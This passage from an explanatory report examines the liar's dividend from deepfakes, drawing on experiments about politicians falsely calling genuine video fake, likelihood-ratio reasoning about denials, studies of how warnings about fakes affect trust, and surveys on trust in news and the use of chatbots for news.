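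The apology is the obvious explanation for the large effect on leadership ratings. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk, so participants were comparing someone who had admitted it with someone who had not. A politician who said nothing might have done nearly as well as one who claimed the video was a deepfake. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it was the customary response to video evidence before deepfakes, but they accept that future studies should also test silence.

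Their own analysis also suggests that most of the benefit came from something other than the belief that the video was fake. The deepfake claim raised suspicion of the video by 0.94 points, and each point of suspicion went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Suspicion therefore accounts for about 0.20 points of the total effect of 1.22. This estimate is rough, because a single question is a noisy measure of suspicion and tends to understate its role. Some participants may also have decided that the politician was tired or ill, which would help the politician without implying that anyone had tampered with the video.

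The apology can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schiff and colleagues also compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and found a gain of only 0.10. That experiment used text and concerned offensive remarks. Apologising for a remark may make a politician seem more decent, whereas admitting to drunkenness in the chamber bears directly on competence and reliability, which the German participants were rating. Those participants could not vote for either politician and had no party loyalty to keep their opinions from changing. Their average age was 30, and 63% were students.

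The clips in the German experiment were also new to participants. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos Schiff and colleagues used were somewhat familiar to respondents, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. A voter who saw a remark on the news years ago has a good reason to reject the claim that it is a deepfake. Real scandals are usually new when someone denies them, so the German experiment is more realistic in this respect.

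These results support the view that falsely calling evidence fake brings a modest benefit against written reports and an uncertain one against video. An experiment that showed four groups the same new clip, with a different response for each group (silence, a flat denial, a deepfake claim or an apology), would settle much of the disagreement. New data are also needed because all this evidence dates from early 2024 or before, when realistic synthetic video was less common than it is now.

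### What a denial is worth

How much a denial should change a viewer's mind depends on how often people deny genuine footage and how often they deny fakes. Suppose that 95% of people who appear in fakes deny that the footage is real, and that 60% of people who appear in genuine clips do the same. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63, and the viewer should multiply the odds that the clip is genuine by this ratio. A viewer who gave the minister's clip a 50% chance of being genuine should lower that to 39% after the minister denies that it is real.

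If he doesn't deny it, she learns much more. Only 5% of people in fakes keep quiet or own up, compared with 40% of people in genuine clips. Not denying it is therefore 8 times as likely if the clip is genuine, and her confidence that it is genuine should rise from 50% to 89%. This is why a guilty politician has so much to gain from a denial. It barely improves on his position before he spoke, but it avoids the much worse position that silence would put him in.

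The 60% is a guess, and the value of a denial depends heavily on it. The next table keeps the share of innocent people who deny at 95% and varies the share of guilty people who do. The last two columns show the viewer's confidence that the clip is genuine after the denial, if she started at 50% (the figure from the minister's example when forgery is easy) or 96% (when it is difficult).

| Guilty people who deny | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 96% |
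|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 10% | 72% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 24% | 89% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 39% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 49% | 96% |

When hardly any guilty people claim that a recording of them is fake, anyone who makes that claim deserves a serious hearing. The claim becomes weaker evidence as more guilty people make it, and it is no evidence at all once they make it as often as innocent people do. The liar's dividend, which is the benefit a guilty person gets from calling a genuine recording fake, therefore depends on most guilty people being too honest or too embarrassed to do the same. It should shrink as the lie becomes routine, but this also harms innocent people, because their true denials become worthless too.

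Cheap forgery, by contrast, makes denials more effective because it weakens recordings as evidence. If 60% of guilty people deny what a clip shows, a denial lowers a viewer's confidence in the person's guilt from 96% to 94% when the clip was strong evidence, but from 50% to 39% when it was weak. The denial reduces the odds of guilt by the same proportion in both cases. It matters more with the weak clip because the viewer was still undecided, so a small change in the odds can change what she does.

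By this standard, people's reactions in the experiments were moderate. In the last of Schiff and colleagues' studies, belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to 36% after the appeal to uncertainty. If those shares were one person's degrees of confidence, the fall would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 0.72, which would be correct if 95% of innocent politicians and 68% of guilty ones denied the remark. The comparison is loose because shares of a population are not degrees of confidence, but people needn't be gullible to produce a drop of this size. A voter can respond sensibly to a denial and still be too lenient with a politician who is lying.

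The ratio also depends on who is speaking. It should be close to 1 for a politician who has called every damaging story fake, true or not. A bad reputation can also keep people from believing a speaker who is telling the truth. The Carnegie Endowment notes that at moments of real danger, people more readily dismiss states with a record of deception, and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside official ones during the war on Iran.

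A denial that other people can check is stronger evidence than a bare one. Suppose half of the ministers who appear in fakes can produce footage of themselves somewhere else that evening, and only 2% of guilty ministers can convincingly forge such footage. An alibi would then have a ratio of 0.04, which should lower the viewer's probability that the minister is guilty from 50% to 4%. Forging an alibi is the other kind of lie that Chesney and Citron described, and better software makes it easier. If 10% of guilty ministers could do it, the ratio would be 0.2 and her estimate should fall only to 17%. Easier forgery therefore weakens an innocent person's best defence as well as the evidence against a guilty one.

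Unlike Trump's remark about the windows, Emmanuel Macron's comments after the French riots of October 2026 were too vague to check. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery but did not identify the images. He may well have been right, since real and fabricated pictures of the same riot can circulate together. But without knowing which pictures he meant, viewers had little reason to change their minds about any particular one.

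Sometimes the person in a genuine video insists that it is real, and people still call it fake. On 12 March 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video about the war with Iran. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how a blurred still from it convinced some people online that he had six fingers and that the video was therefore AI-generated. A debate followed over whether he was alive, and three videos failed to settle it. Israel's government would have said he was alive whether or not he was, so its assurances and further official footage carried little weight with anyone who already suspected it of lying. Testimony from a reporter from a hostile country who had met him would have been better evidence. Many people instead examined the footage themselves or ran it through software. Chowdhury blames misapplied forensic techniques, broken AI tools and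 paranoia for keeping the argument going.

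## How awareness of fakes lowers belief in genuine news

Some people thought Netanyahu's video was fake without any politician suggesting it. They knew that AI could make such a video, and a blurred hand led them to think it had. Warnings about deepfakes could leave people worse informed if they encourage that kind of suspicion.

### Believing less and discerning better

To tell whether a warning about AI fakes helped, researchers have to measure belief in true news items as well as false ones. Discernment is the gap between the two. Suppose people believe 70% of true items and 40% of false ones before the warning, and 60% and 30% after it. The gap is 30 points both times, so discernment hasn't improved. This is general scepticism, which means lower belief in all items, true and false alike, without better discernment. A researcher who tested only false items would miss the drop in belief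 in true ones and call the warning a success. If belief in false items had fallen to 30% while belief in true ones stayed at 70%, the gap would have grown to 40 points.

The harm from general scepticism depends on how many of the items are false. The table uses the example's figures to show what share of items people would judge correctly.

| Share of items that are false | Correct before the warning | Correct after it |
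|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.5% | 60.5% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 61% | 69% |

Experiments often use equal numbers of true and false items, and with that mix the extra scepticism doesn't change accuracy. Ordinary news is closer to the top row. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, cite estimates that disinformation makes up between 1% and 6% of what the average person in the United States and Europe sees. Those estimates date from 2022 and the share may be higher now, but in this example it would have to exceed 50% before general scepticism improved accuracy.

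Warnings can also widen the gap between belief in true and false news while making people's judgments less accurate overall. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which warnings lowered belief in both kinds of news, but more so in fake news. Suppose belief in true items fell from 70% to 65% and belief in false ones from 40% to 25%. The gap would widen from 30 points to 40. But if only 5% of the items were false, the share judged correctly would fall from 69.5% to 65.5%, because most of the newly doubted items would be true.

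### The first experiments

In an early experiment, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Only a minority believed Obama had said it, but many were left unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested how a warning about deepfakes affects people who may be watching a genuine video. In the first of two experiments in 2020, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording and half saw a version with a synthetic face. Half of each group also read a warning, placed above the clip, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

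Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, or about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the warning didn't clearly raise suspicion of the real video more. It also didn't help people tell the two apart.

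The second experiment used footage of a real politician, Mitt Romney, promising in 2002 to protect a woman's right to choose. The researchers showed it to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. Among those who read a warning, 35% agreed that the video was a deepfake, compared with 24% of those who didn't. The share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion was also 14 percentage points lower among those who read the warning.

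Part of this reaction was reasonable, since such a promise is surprising from a Republican. But the warning also appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could easily take it as a hint about that clip. The effect is probably smaller in everyday life, where someone might hear about deepfakes on the evening news and watch a politician's speech a week later without any such hint.

### Lessons and news coverage

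Tulin and colleagues separated the warning from the items people had to judge. In November 2023 they divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce a fake news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether each event had ever happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

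The group that had watched the video about disinformation was more likely to call an item fake than the group that watched nothing (odds ratio 1.16). Since participants called about half of all items fake, this means roughly 4 more items in every 100. The researchers found no sign that the increase differed between true and false items. The group that learned about potato cars fell between the other two and did not differ clearly from either.

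To test whether people had become better at telling true from false, Tulin and colleagues used a score from signal detection theory that separates this ability from a general leaning towards one answer. A score of 0 means guessing. The average was 0.12 among those who watched nothing and 0.14 among those who watched the video about disinformation. For a person with no leaning either way, both scores correspond to getting about 52% or 53% of answers right. Unsurprisingly, the video didn't help people spot fakes, since it contained no tips on how to do so.

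Even the rise in scepticism is less certain than it looks. The regression that found it treated each participant's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which can make a chance result appear significant. When the researchers calculated one score per person for the tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly.

Participants who were unfamiliar with generative AI before the study had about a third higher odds of calling an item fake than those who were familiar with it. This difference was larger than the one the video made, and it complicates the idea that knowing about AI makes people suspicious. Familiarity may not be the cause, since the two groups may also differ in age or education. But people who have only vaguely heard of convincing fakes may overestimate how common they are, and those who have used the tools may do so less.

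Dobber and colleagues had expected worrying coverage of AI to make people unsure of what was true, and so turn back to journalists, who check their facts. In June 2023 they gave each of 658 Dutch adults one of six articles in the style of a well-known news site. Five were about generative AI, each with a different slant, and the sixth was about older workers.

The results went the other way. On a seven-point scale of trust in journalism, people who read the alarmist article about AI scored 0.44 points lower (about 0.37 standard deviations) than people who read about older workers. Those who read an article that stressed what society could lose scored 0.35 points lower (about 0.29 standard deviations) than the same group. Neither article made readers significantly less certain in judging which of four captioned news pictures were real, and neither changed how much they intended to use journalistic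 sources.

An alarmist article is also a piece of journalism, so some readers may have thought less of journalists for writing it. Chance may also have contributed to the drop, since the researchers compared five articles with the control on several outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. The true drop after the alarmist article could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.75 points. Separate scales for scepticism and cynicism towards journalism showed no significant change.

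### After being fooled

In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) studied people who learned that they had fallen for a fake. They gave 951 Germans a real or fake clip, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and questioned them before and after telling them whether it was real. In all three formats, people who had been given a fake rated media as less credible afterwards, while the ratings of those given a real clip did not fall. Learning the truth also affected people's confidence that they could tell real media from fake, even when their own clip was authentic.

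Someone who mistakes a fake clip for a real one in a study has good reason to doubt her ability to spot fakes, but much less reason to lose trust in media in general. Researchers chose the clip to deceive her, so it is poor evidence of how often broadcasters air fakes.

The doubt may also be confined to one medium. In a two-wave online experiment, Choi (2026), in *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, showed people fake celebrity news as text or video. Difficulty judging whether an item was authentic lowered people's confidence in their judgement, and those with less confidence then found later, unrelated fake news in the same medium less credible. But the later items were also fake, so the extra doubt was correct, and the result can't show whether people would have doubted genuine news as much.

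Hearing a politician falsely call a video a deepfake may do less to trust in media, since Grohmann and colleagues found no significant drop.

### Doubt that has little to do with detection

In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analyses 106 of the most-liked comments on the post and classes 82% of them as distrustful. The reasons people gave suggest that they were not good at detecting the fake, since about 37% of the reasons concerned Gould's reputation or motives and only 10% mentioned AI. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording as real but disputed his account of it, for example by arguing that the army had good reason to take over buildings near its bases. The study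 still counts these people as distrustful because they rejected the post as a whole.

The most-liked comments are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion, and people don't always give their real reasons. Still, someone who rejects a fake because she dislikes the person who posted it will probably believe the next one if a friend posts it.

The same way of judging can lead people to reject genuine footage. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed footage of him as AI-generated, and others suggested it showed a twin or a humanoid robot. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the story. Of 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing he was dead, 47% disbelieved the video or were unsure about it. A third of respondents said the rumour of his death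 had made them happy, which may help explain why some didn't want to give it up.

People do sometimes think about the technology. When Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, 35% of the reasons people gave for disbelieving him were that AI could not have made it. One commenter pointed out that the voices overlapped in a way that was too hard for AI then. This was a sensible argument in July 2023, but it gets weaker as the software improves.

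Americans judge scandals in a similar way. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from WashU, where the political scientist Christopher Lucas works, describes two experiments in 2020 with 5,724 people. Participants were more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party, regardless of the supporting evidence. Such voters might have found a reason to dismiss an embarrassing video even before deepfakes existed, but deepfakes give them a more respectable reason to do so.

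Poor picture quality can lower belief too, even when nobody has a political stake in the content. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, filmed an unknown presenter explaining how viruses work, and tested versions of the video on 1,053 Americans in 2023. In the first experiment, they laid a ghostly moving copy of the picture over the original. Viewers rated the clean version 6.2 out of 7 for credibility and the ghosted version 5.8, although the presenter said the same things in both. In another experiment, replacing both the presenter's face and voice with synthetic ones lowered the rating from 6.2 to 5.6. Viewers learned roughly as much from the synthetic version as from the real one.

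Distortion has a modest and not very consistent effect on credibility. When Wegmann and colleagues used a fainter ghost image, or delayed the sound by a second, credibility was not significantly lower than for the clean version. They also used a calm educational video, and people may judge footage of a riot differently. But a witness who films a riot on a cheap phone will often produce a worse picture than a forger with good software. If viewers treat a bad picture as a sign of fakery, they may doubt the genuine clip and believe the fake.

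### How large and how lasting

A single warning seems to have a fairly small effect. In the Canadian experiment, it raised the share of items that people called fake by about 4 percentage points. A warning right above the Romney clip raised the share of people who called it a deepfake by about 10 points. The larger effect would matter in a close election or a criminal trial, but most people who read that warning still did not call the clip fake.

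Neither Ternovski and colleagues nor Tulin and colleagues measured how long the suspicion lasted. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory predicts that it should fade, because people accept what they hear until something triggers suspicion, and later drift back to accepting things. The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which deepfakes made people think worse of the politicians shown in them, but the negative feelings had largely faded by the end of a week.

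Even if the suspicion raised by one warning fades within a week, people who hear a new warning every few days can stay suspicious for years. The experiments can't detect this, because their control groups had been hearing the same warnings as everyone else. They measure only the effect of one more warning, which could be small because earlier ones have already made people suspicious. Some of this background suspicion may show in answers about the clean version of the virus video. Across the three experiments by Wegmann and colleagues, between 10% and 14% of the people who watched it said that someone had digitally altered it, and another 36% to 43% said they didn't know. Some of them may have meant ordinary editing, and the question itself may have made others suspicious. Without similar figures from before deepfakes, nobody can say how much of the doubt is new.

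Most of this evidence comes from 2020 to 2023. Fakes are more common now, so some of the extra doubt that would have been a mistake then may be justified today, at least for clips without a known source.

### Lessons that improve discernment

Some lessons do help people recognise fakes without making them doubt real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. One lesson described common signs of a deepfake image, and another showed them. The third was a game about identifying fakes, the fourth let people practise on a series of images with feedback, and the fifth explained how AI makes deepfakes. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in the real images.

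With the Canadian video, Tulin and colleagues told people that convincing fakes exist but gave them no way to recognise one, so their only precaution was to believe less. People who have learned what to look for can instead doubt the images that deserve it. However, the 13 points are the best result from five lessons and apply to still images, so lessons about video may work less well.

Evidence about text points in a similar direction. Dobber and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of inoculation, in which people get a warning and a small dose of the misinformation. It found that inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations and did not make people doubt accurate information. Dobber and colleagues caution that many of the studies warned people about a particular claim and then tested them on the same topic, so the benefit may not carry over to news in general.

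A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Claims like this need to be checked against genuine clips, because people who had just become suspicious of every clip would also catch more fakes.

A lesson about visible flaws is also useful only while fakes have them. Someone who has learned to count fingers may trust a fake with the right number more than she would have before the lesson. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people that a video without visible flaws may still be fake, and that they should check its source and context as well. None of the five lessons Geissler and colleagues tested was about checking sources. Such a lesson would probably stay useful for longer, because better software can remove a fake's visible flaws but can't supply a trustworthy witness.

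## What surveys show about trust in news and the use of AI to check facts

If the substitution hypothesis is right, AI use should grow most where trust in news falls. Large surveys measure both, so they offer a rough test.

### Trust in news

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) measures trust in news by the share of people who agree that you can trust most news most of the time. In 2026, 37% agreed, down from 40% in each of the previous three years. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets.

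People's opinions of particular outlets changed much less. In the five countries where trust in news fell furthest, no outlet lost nearly as much trust as news in general. The institute thinks this is partly because people now get more of their news from social media and chatbots, which they trust less. Someone may therefore trust "most news" less but trust her usual newspaper as much as before. If so, the use of AI and social media could have caused some of the fall in trust, rather than resulted from it.

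In the United States, trust in the news has recently gone up. The polling company Gallup asks people how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In 2025, 28% said a great deal or a fair amount, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, reports that the share has since risen, mainly because more Republicans trust the news. Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, puts it at 33% in the latest poll, which ran from 1 to 17 September 2026. Over the year, trust rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and slipped from 51% to 50% among Democrats.

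The Pew Research Center found a similar rise in the same month. Eddy (2026), in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, reports that 62% of US adults had a lot of or some trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56% a year earlier. The figure had been 76% in 2016 and 67% in March 2025. But YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that Republicans' average net trust in the outlets it asked about (the share calling an outlet trustworthy minus the share calling it untrustworthy) fell slightly, from −1 to −6. YouGov asks about named outlets such as CNN and the BBC, and a Republican may dislike those more while thinking better of "the media", a phrase that could also bring Fox News to mind.

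Other American polls give much lower figures than Pew's. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC and USAFacts in which no more than 27% of adults trusted any one source of information. In Gallup's June poll on confidence in institutions (Gallup, 2026), newspapers and television news both scored below 20%. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* gives the wording of the older question. The table compares these polls with the American part of the Reuters Institute's survey and with a survey by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis, described in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026).

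| Source | Date | What people rated | Answers counted as trust | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy | September 2026 | Information from national news organisations | A lot, some | 62% |
| Shin | October 2025 | Political information from traditional media | Just about always, most of the time | 37% |
| Saad | September 2026 | Newspapers, television and radio | A great deal, a fair amount | 33% |
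| Reuters Institute | Early 2026 | Most news | Agree that you can trust it most of the time | 25% |
| Radcliffe and Burton | July–August 2026 | National television news | A great deal, quite a bit | 22% |
| Gallup | June 2026 | Newspapers | A great deal, quite a lot | 17% |

Much of the difference between polls comes from how pollsters count lukewarm answers. Pew counts "some" trust as trust, but Gallup's June figure of 17% for confidence in newspapers leaves out the 35% who had "some" confidence. Including them would raise it to 52%. The figure from any one poll is therefore a poor measure of trust, and only answers to the same question in different years can show a trend.

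Synthetic media can't explain most of the long decline in trust in news. According to Gallup, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the media in the 1970s, 53% did in 1997 and 40% did in 2020. So about 30 of the 37 points lost since the 1970s were lost by 2020, when deepfakes were still fairly crude. Video generators kept improving between September 2025 and September 2026, yet both Gallup and Pew found Americans trusting the news more, the opposite of what we would expect if fakes were driving the decline. Most of the rise Gallup found came from one party, which suggests that politics had more to do with it than people's views of recordings.

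### How many people get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the markets it surveyed get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette (2026) reports that weekly use stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom, but doubled to 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea.

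Overall AI use has grown faster than this. In six countries that the institute surveyed separately, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Some people probably ask a chatbot about the news because they already ask it about other things, and would do so regardless of how much they trusted journalists.

Overall, 20% of people trust news from chatbots. The share is 44% among those who use them and 17% among those who don't. If "users" means the 10% who get news from a chatbot each week, these figures are consistent and show that reliance and trust often don't go together. Out of every 100 people, about 4 use chatbots for news and trust them, about 6 use them without saying that they trust them, and about 15 trust them but don't use them.

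The gap in trust between chatbot users (44%) and non-users (17%) partly reflects who chooses to use chatbots. People who expected good answers were more likely to start using one, and some who got bad answers will have stopped and now count as non-users. Using a chatbot may also increase trust, but a survey that questions each person once can't show how much of the gap this explains.

Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare* describes a May 2026 poll of 2,062 American adults, in which 7% relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount and 57% did not rely on it at all. Shin reports a higher figure from the Weidenbaum Center's survey of 2,954 Americans, in which about two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the previous week, but this includes people who came across it while asking about something else. Of these 682 people, 33% said they had used a chatbot to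 look for political information, or about 8% of the whole sample. In the same survey, 12% trusted political information from chatbots at least most of the time, and more than half almost never trusted it.

### Where people say they would check

Getting news from a chatbot is different from asking it whether a story is true. For its *Digital News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute asked 97,055 people where they would usually go if they decided to check something important in online news that they suspected was false, misleading or fake. They could choose as many places as they liked.

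| Where they would check | All | Aged 18–34 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| A search engine | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| An AI chatbot | 9% | 13% | 7% |

Younger people were almost twice as likely as older people to name a chatbot as a place they would check, but nearly as likely to name a trusted news source. They seem to have added AI without dropping other sources.

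The 9% who would check with a chatbot outnumbered the 7% who got news from one each week at the time, so some people who didn't use AI for news would still have asked it about a suspicious story. The 9% may understate how many would end up reading an AI's answer, because search engines now put AI summaries above some of their results. It may also be too high. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* acknowledges that people may exaggerate how often and how thoroughly they check things. Records of what people ask chatbots are better evidence of this than surveys.

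Among people who trust most news, 46% would check a suspect story with a news source they trust, compared with 34% of those who don't. So about a third of the people who distrust news in general still have an outlet they would check with. According to the substitution hypothesis, the rest of that group should be unusually likely to name a chatbot, but the institute's chapter on checking breaks down only the answers about news sources by trust in news.

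The survey breaks down the chatbot answers by education and politics, and neither breakdown suggests that people are replacing trusted news sources with AI. Only 29% of people with little formal education would check with a trusted news source, compared with 46% of the highly educated. But 9% of the less educated named a chatbot, compared with 10% of the highly educated, and we would expect the less educated to name one more often if they were using AI instead.

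A fifth of respondents couldn't say whether they were on the left, in the centre or on the right, which the institute considers a frequent sign of distance or even alienation from conventional politics. Only 24% of them would check with a trusted news source, and 5% would ask a chatbot, about half the share among everyone else. Another 29% didn't know where they would check. People who have drifted away from institutions seem more likely not to know where to check than to have replaced them with a chatbot. This is closer to Rini's learned helplessness than to substitution, although people who don't know where to check a story don't necessarily believe whatever they like.

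### Hungary, Romania, Turkey and Hong Kong

The best survey evidence for substitution is that some people ask chatbots to judge news sources. Across 45 markets, 33% of those who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. The Reuters Institute reports that this use ranks high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is not very free. A reader in Istanbul who assumes that the government pressures every newspaper has a reason to want an opinion from outside the country's media.

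These readers are still a small group, about 3% of the public (a third of the 10% who use chatbots for news). Someone who asks a chatbot about a source may also still rely on sources. The reader in Istanbul, for example, may want help choosing a newspaper.

The ranking of uses within each country is also uncertain. Each market has about 2,000 respondents, of whom typically around 200 use chatbots for news, and a share of 33% among 200 people has a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points either way. Across all the markets, 35% used chatbots to get the latest news, 34% to summarise it, 33% to assess a source and 30% to make news easier to understand. These shares are so close that chance alone could move one of these uses up or down a couple of places in a given country. Chance is less likely to explain why assessing sources ranks high in four places where people have good reason to doubt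 the press, but the institute offers these places as examples, and assessing sources may rank low in other low-trust markets.

Even a strong pattern across countries may not hold for the people in them. Suppose that 25% of people in one country trust the news and 50% do in another. In the first, 18% of those who trust the news use chatbots for it, as do 10% of those who don't. In the second, the figures are 8% and 4%. People who trust the news use chatbots more in both countries, but overall use is 12% in the low-trust country and 6% in the high-trust one, which makes it look as if people turn to chatbots because they distrust the news. Something else about the first country, such as a younger population or a habit of getting news through apps, would have to explain its higher use.

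Existing habits may explain some of the growth in the use of chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute finds most of that growth in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through search engines and social media. The United States doesn't fit well with the idea that people turn to chatbots when they lose trust in the news. Between the institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys, trust in news there fell by 5 percentage points to 25%, one of the lowest figures anywhere, but weekly use of chatbots for news didn't grow.

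### The people who use chatbots for news

People who use chatbots for news follow the news more than other people do, which suggests that they aren't turning to chatbots because they are fed up with it. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", based on how often they get news and how interested they are in it, compared with 22% of all respondents. Trust in news has also held up better among news lovers than in the population as a whole. Chatbot use is higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. The institute thinks this is partly because people at the extremes tend to be more interested in news, so it isn't necessarily a sign of alienation from mainstream media.

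People who get news from AI mostly give practical reasons for doing so. The most common are wanting more depth or explanation (42%) and finding AI faster than other ways of getting news (39%). About a quarter say they go to a chatbot first for most things. People who already distrust journalists might also give these answers, so distrust could still be a deeper cause.

The institute found that 42% of users say they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original story. Compared with people who click through from search engines or social media, they are more likely to do so to verify the story or learn more about its source. In these cases they are using journalism to check the AI, the reverse of what substitution predicts.

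The use of chatbots for news also closely tracks trust in them, both across markets and among individuals. We would expect this if people chose chatbots on their merits. Some people may still be substituting chatbots for newspapers, because distrust of newspapers could make them think well of chatbots, but the pattern means that distrust of newspapers is not enough by itself.

### Republicans and Democrats

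Comparing Democrats with Republicans is better than comparing countries, because the two parties differ greatly in how much they trust the news but share the same country and chatbots. In Shin's data, more than half of Democrats trusted political information from traditional media at least most of the time, compared with about one in four Republicans. Republicans should therefore trust chatbots more than Democrats do if people substitute chatbots for news they distrust, and less if that distrust spills over to chatbots. About one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots.

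Chatbot use was almost as even. In the week before the survey, 22% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats had got political information from a chatbot. The 3-point difference is in the direction we would expect if people substituted AI for news they distrust, but it could be chance in a sample of this size. Independents are perhaps a better test, because they trusted traditional media about as little as Republicans did and were much less likely to use it (59% compared with 73%). If people who leave newspapers and television turned to AI, independents should have used chatbots more than Republicans and Democrats did, but their figure was 20%.

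This may mean that trust in news has little to do with trust in AI. Or substitution and spillover may be cancelling out, with some Republicans turning to AI because they distrust the press and others distrusting both. Either could produce the same average. Party is also only a proxy for trust, and Republicans differ from Democrats in age, education and much else that affects whether a person uses a chatbot.

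Age differences are also evidence against the idea that people use AI as a substitute for news they distrust. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 27% had got political information from a chatbot, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Yet about four in ten people in every age group trusted traditional media. Lower trust in the news therefore can't be the main reason young people use AI more. Familiarity with the technology is the most likely explanation.

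Some attitudes in Gallup's May poll fit spillover better. Gallup asked what would increase people's trust when a news organisation says it has used AI, and 39% answered that the use of AI would reduce their trust. The share was 43% among adults under 50 and 34% among older adults, even though the younger group relied more on AI for news. Some younger adults may use chatbots themselves but object when news organisations use AI, or the users and the objectors may be different people.

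Repeating the Weidenbaum Center's October 2025 survey now could help show whether Republicans were using chatbots as a substitute for the news media. Their trust in the media was close to its lowest level at the time, and Gallup has since measured a recovery. If they were using chatbots as a substitute, that recovery should have made them less keen on AI than Democrats with similar habits.

### Worry about what is real

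The question in these surveys closest to the subject of recordings is about concern over what is real and fake online. The Reuters Institute found that 62% of people were concerned in 2026, up 4 points in a year. Concern rose by at least 4 points in every western European market, and the institute lists deepfakes, low-quality AI content and politically motivated misinformation among the reasons.

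Chatbot use for news did not increase in France and Germany, although it should have risen in those countries too if doubts about recordings were sending people to AI. Concern in the United Kingdom is among the highest in the survey, yet the country has the lowest chatbot use of any market and the lowest trust in chatbots' answers, at 6%. But two of the five markets with the most concern are African, and the institute's 2025 report found that use of generative AI for news was much higher in parts of Africa and Asia than in Europe. High concern therefore coincides with low use of AI in some places and perhaps with high use in others.

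The question about concern also covers false headlines and misleading statistics, so a person could be very worried without doubting video in particular. People who worry about fakes also keep watching news video. In the same survey, 77% said they watch it online every week, and for the first time a majority did so in every market, although this doesn't show that they believe what they see.

Pollsters could better measure trust in recordings by asking about a particular recording and where it appeared. For example, they could ask some people how sure they would be that a minister took a bribe if they saw a video of it on an anonymous account, and ask others the same about a video from a broadcaster they use. They could also ask both groups where they would check it. Asking these questions every year would show whether belief in recordings is falling, whether it is falling only for clips without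 a known source, and whether the people who doubt recordings most are the ones who ask a chatbot.

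## Whether distrust of media moves people towards AI or away from it

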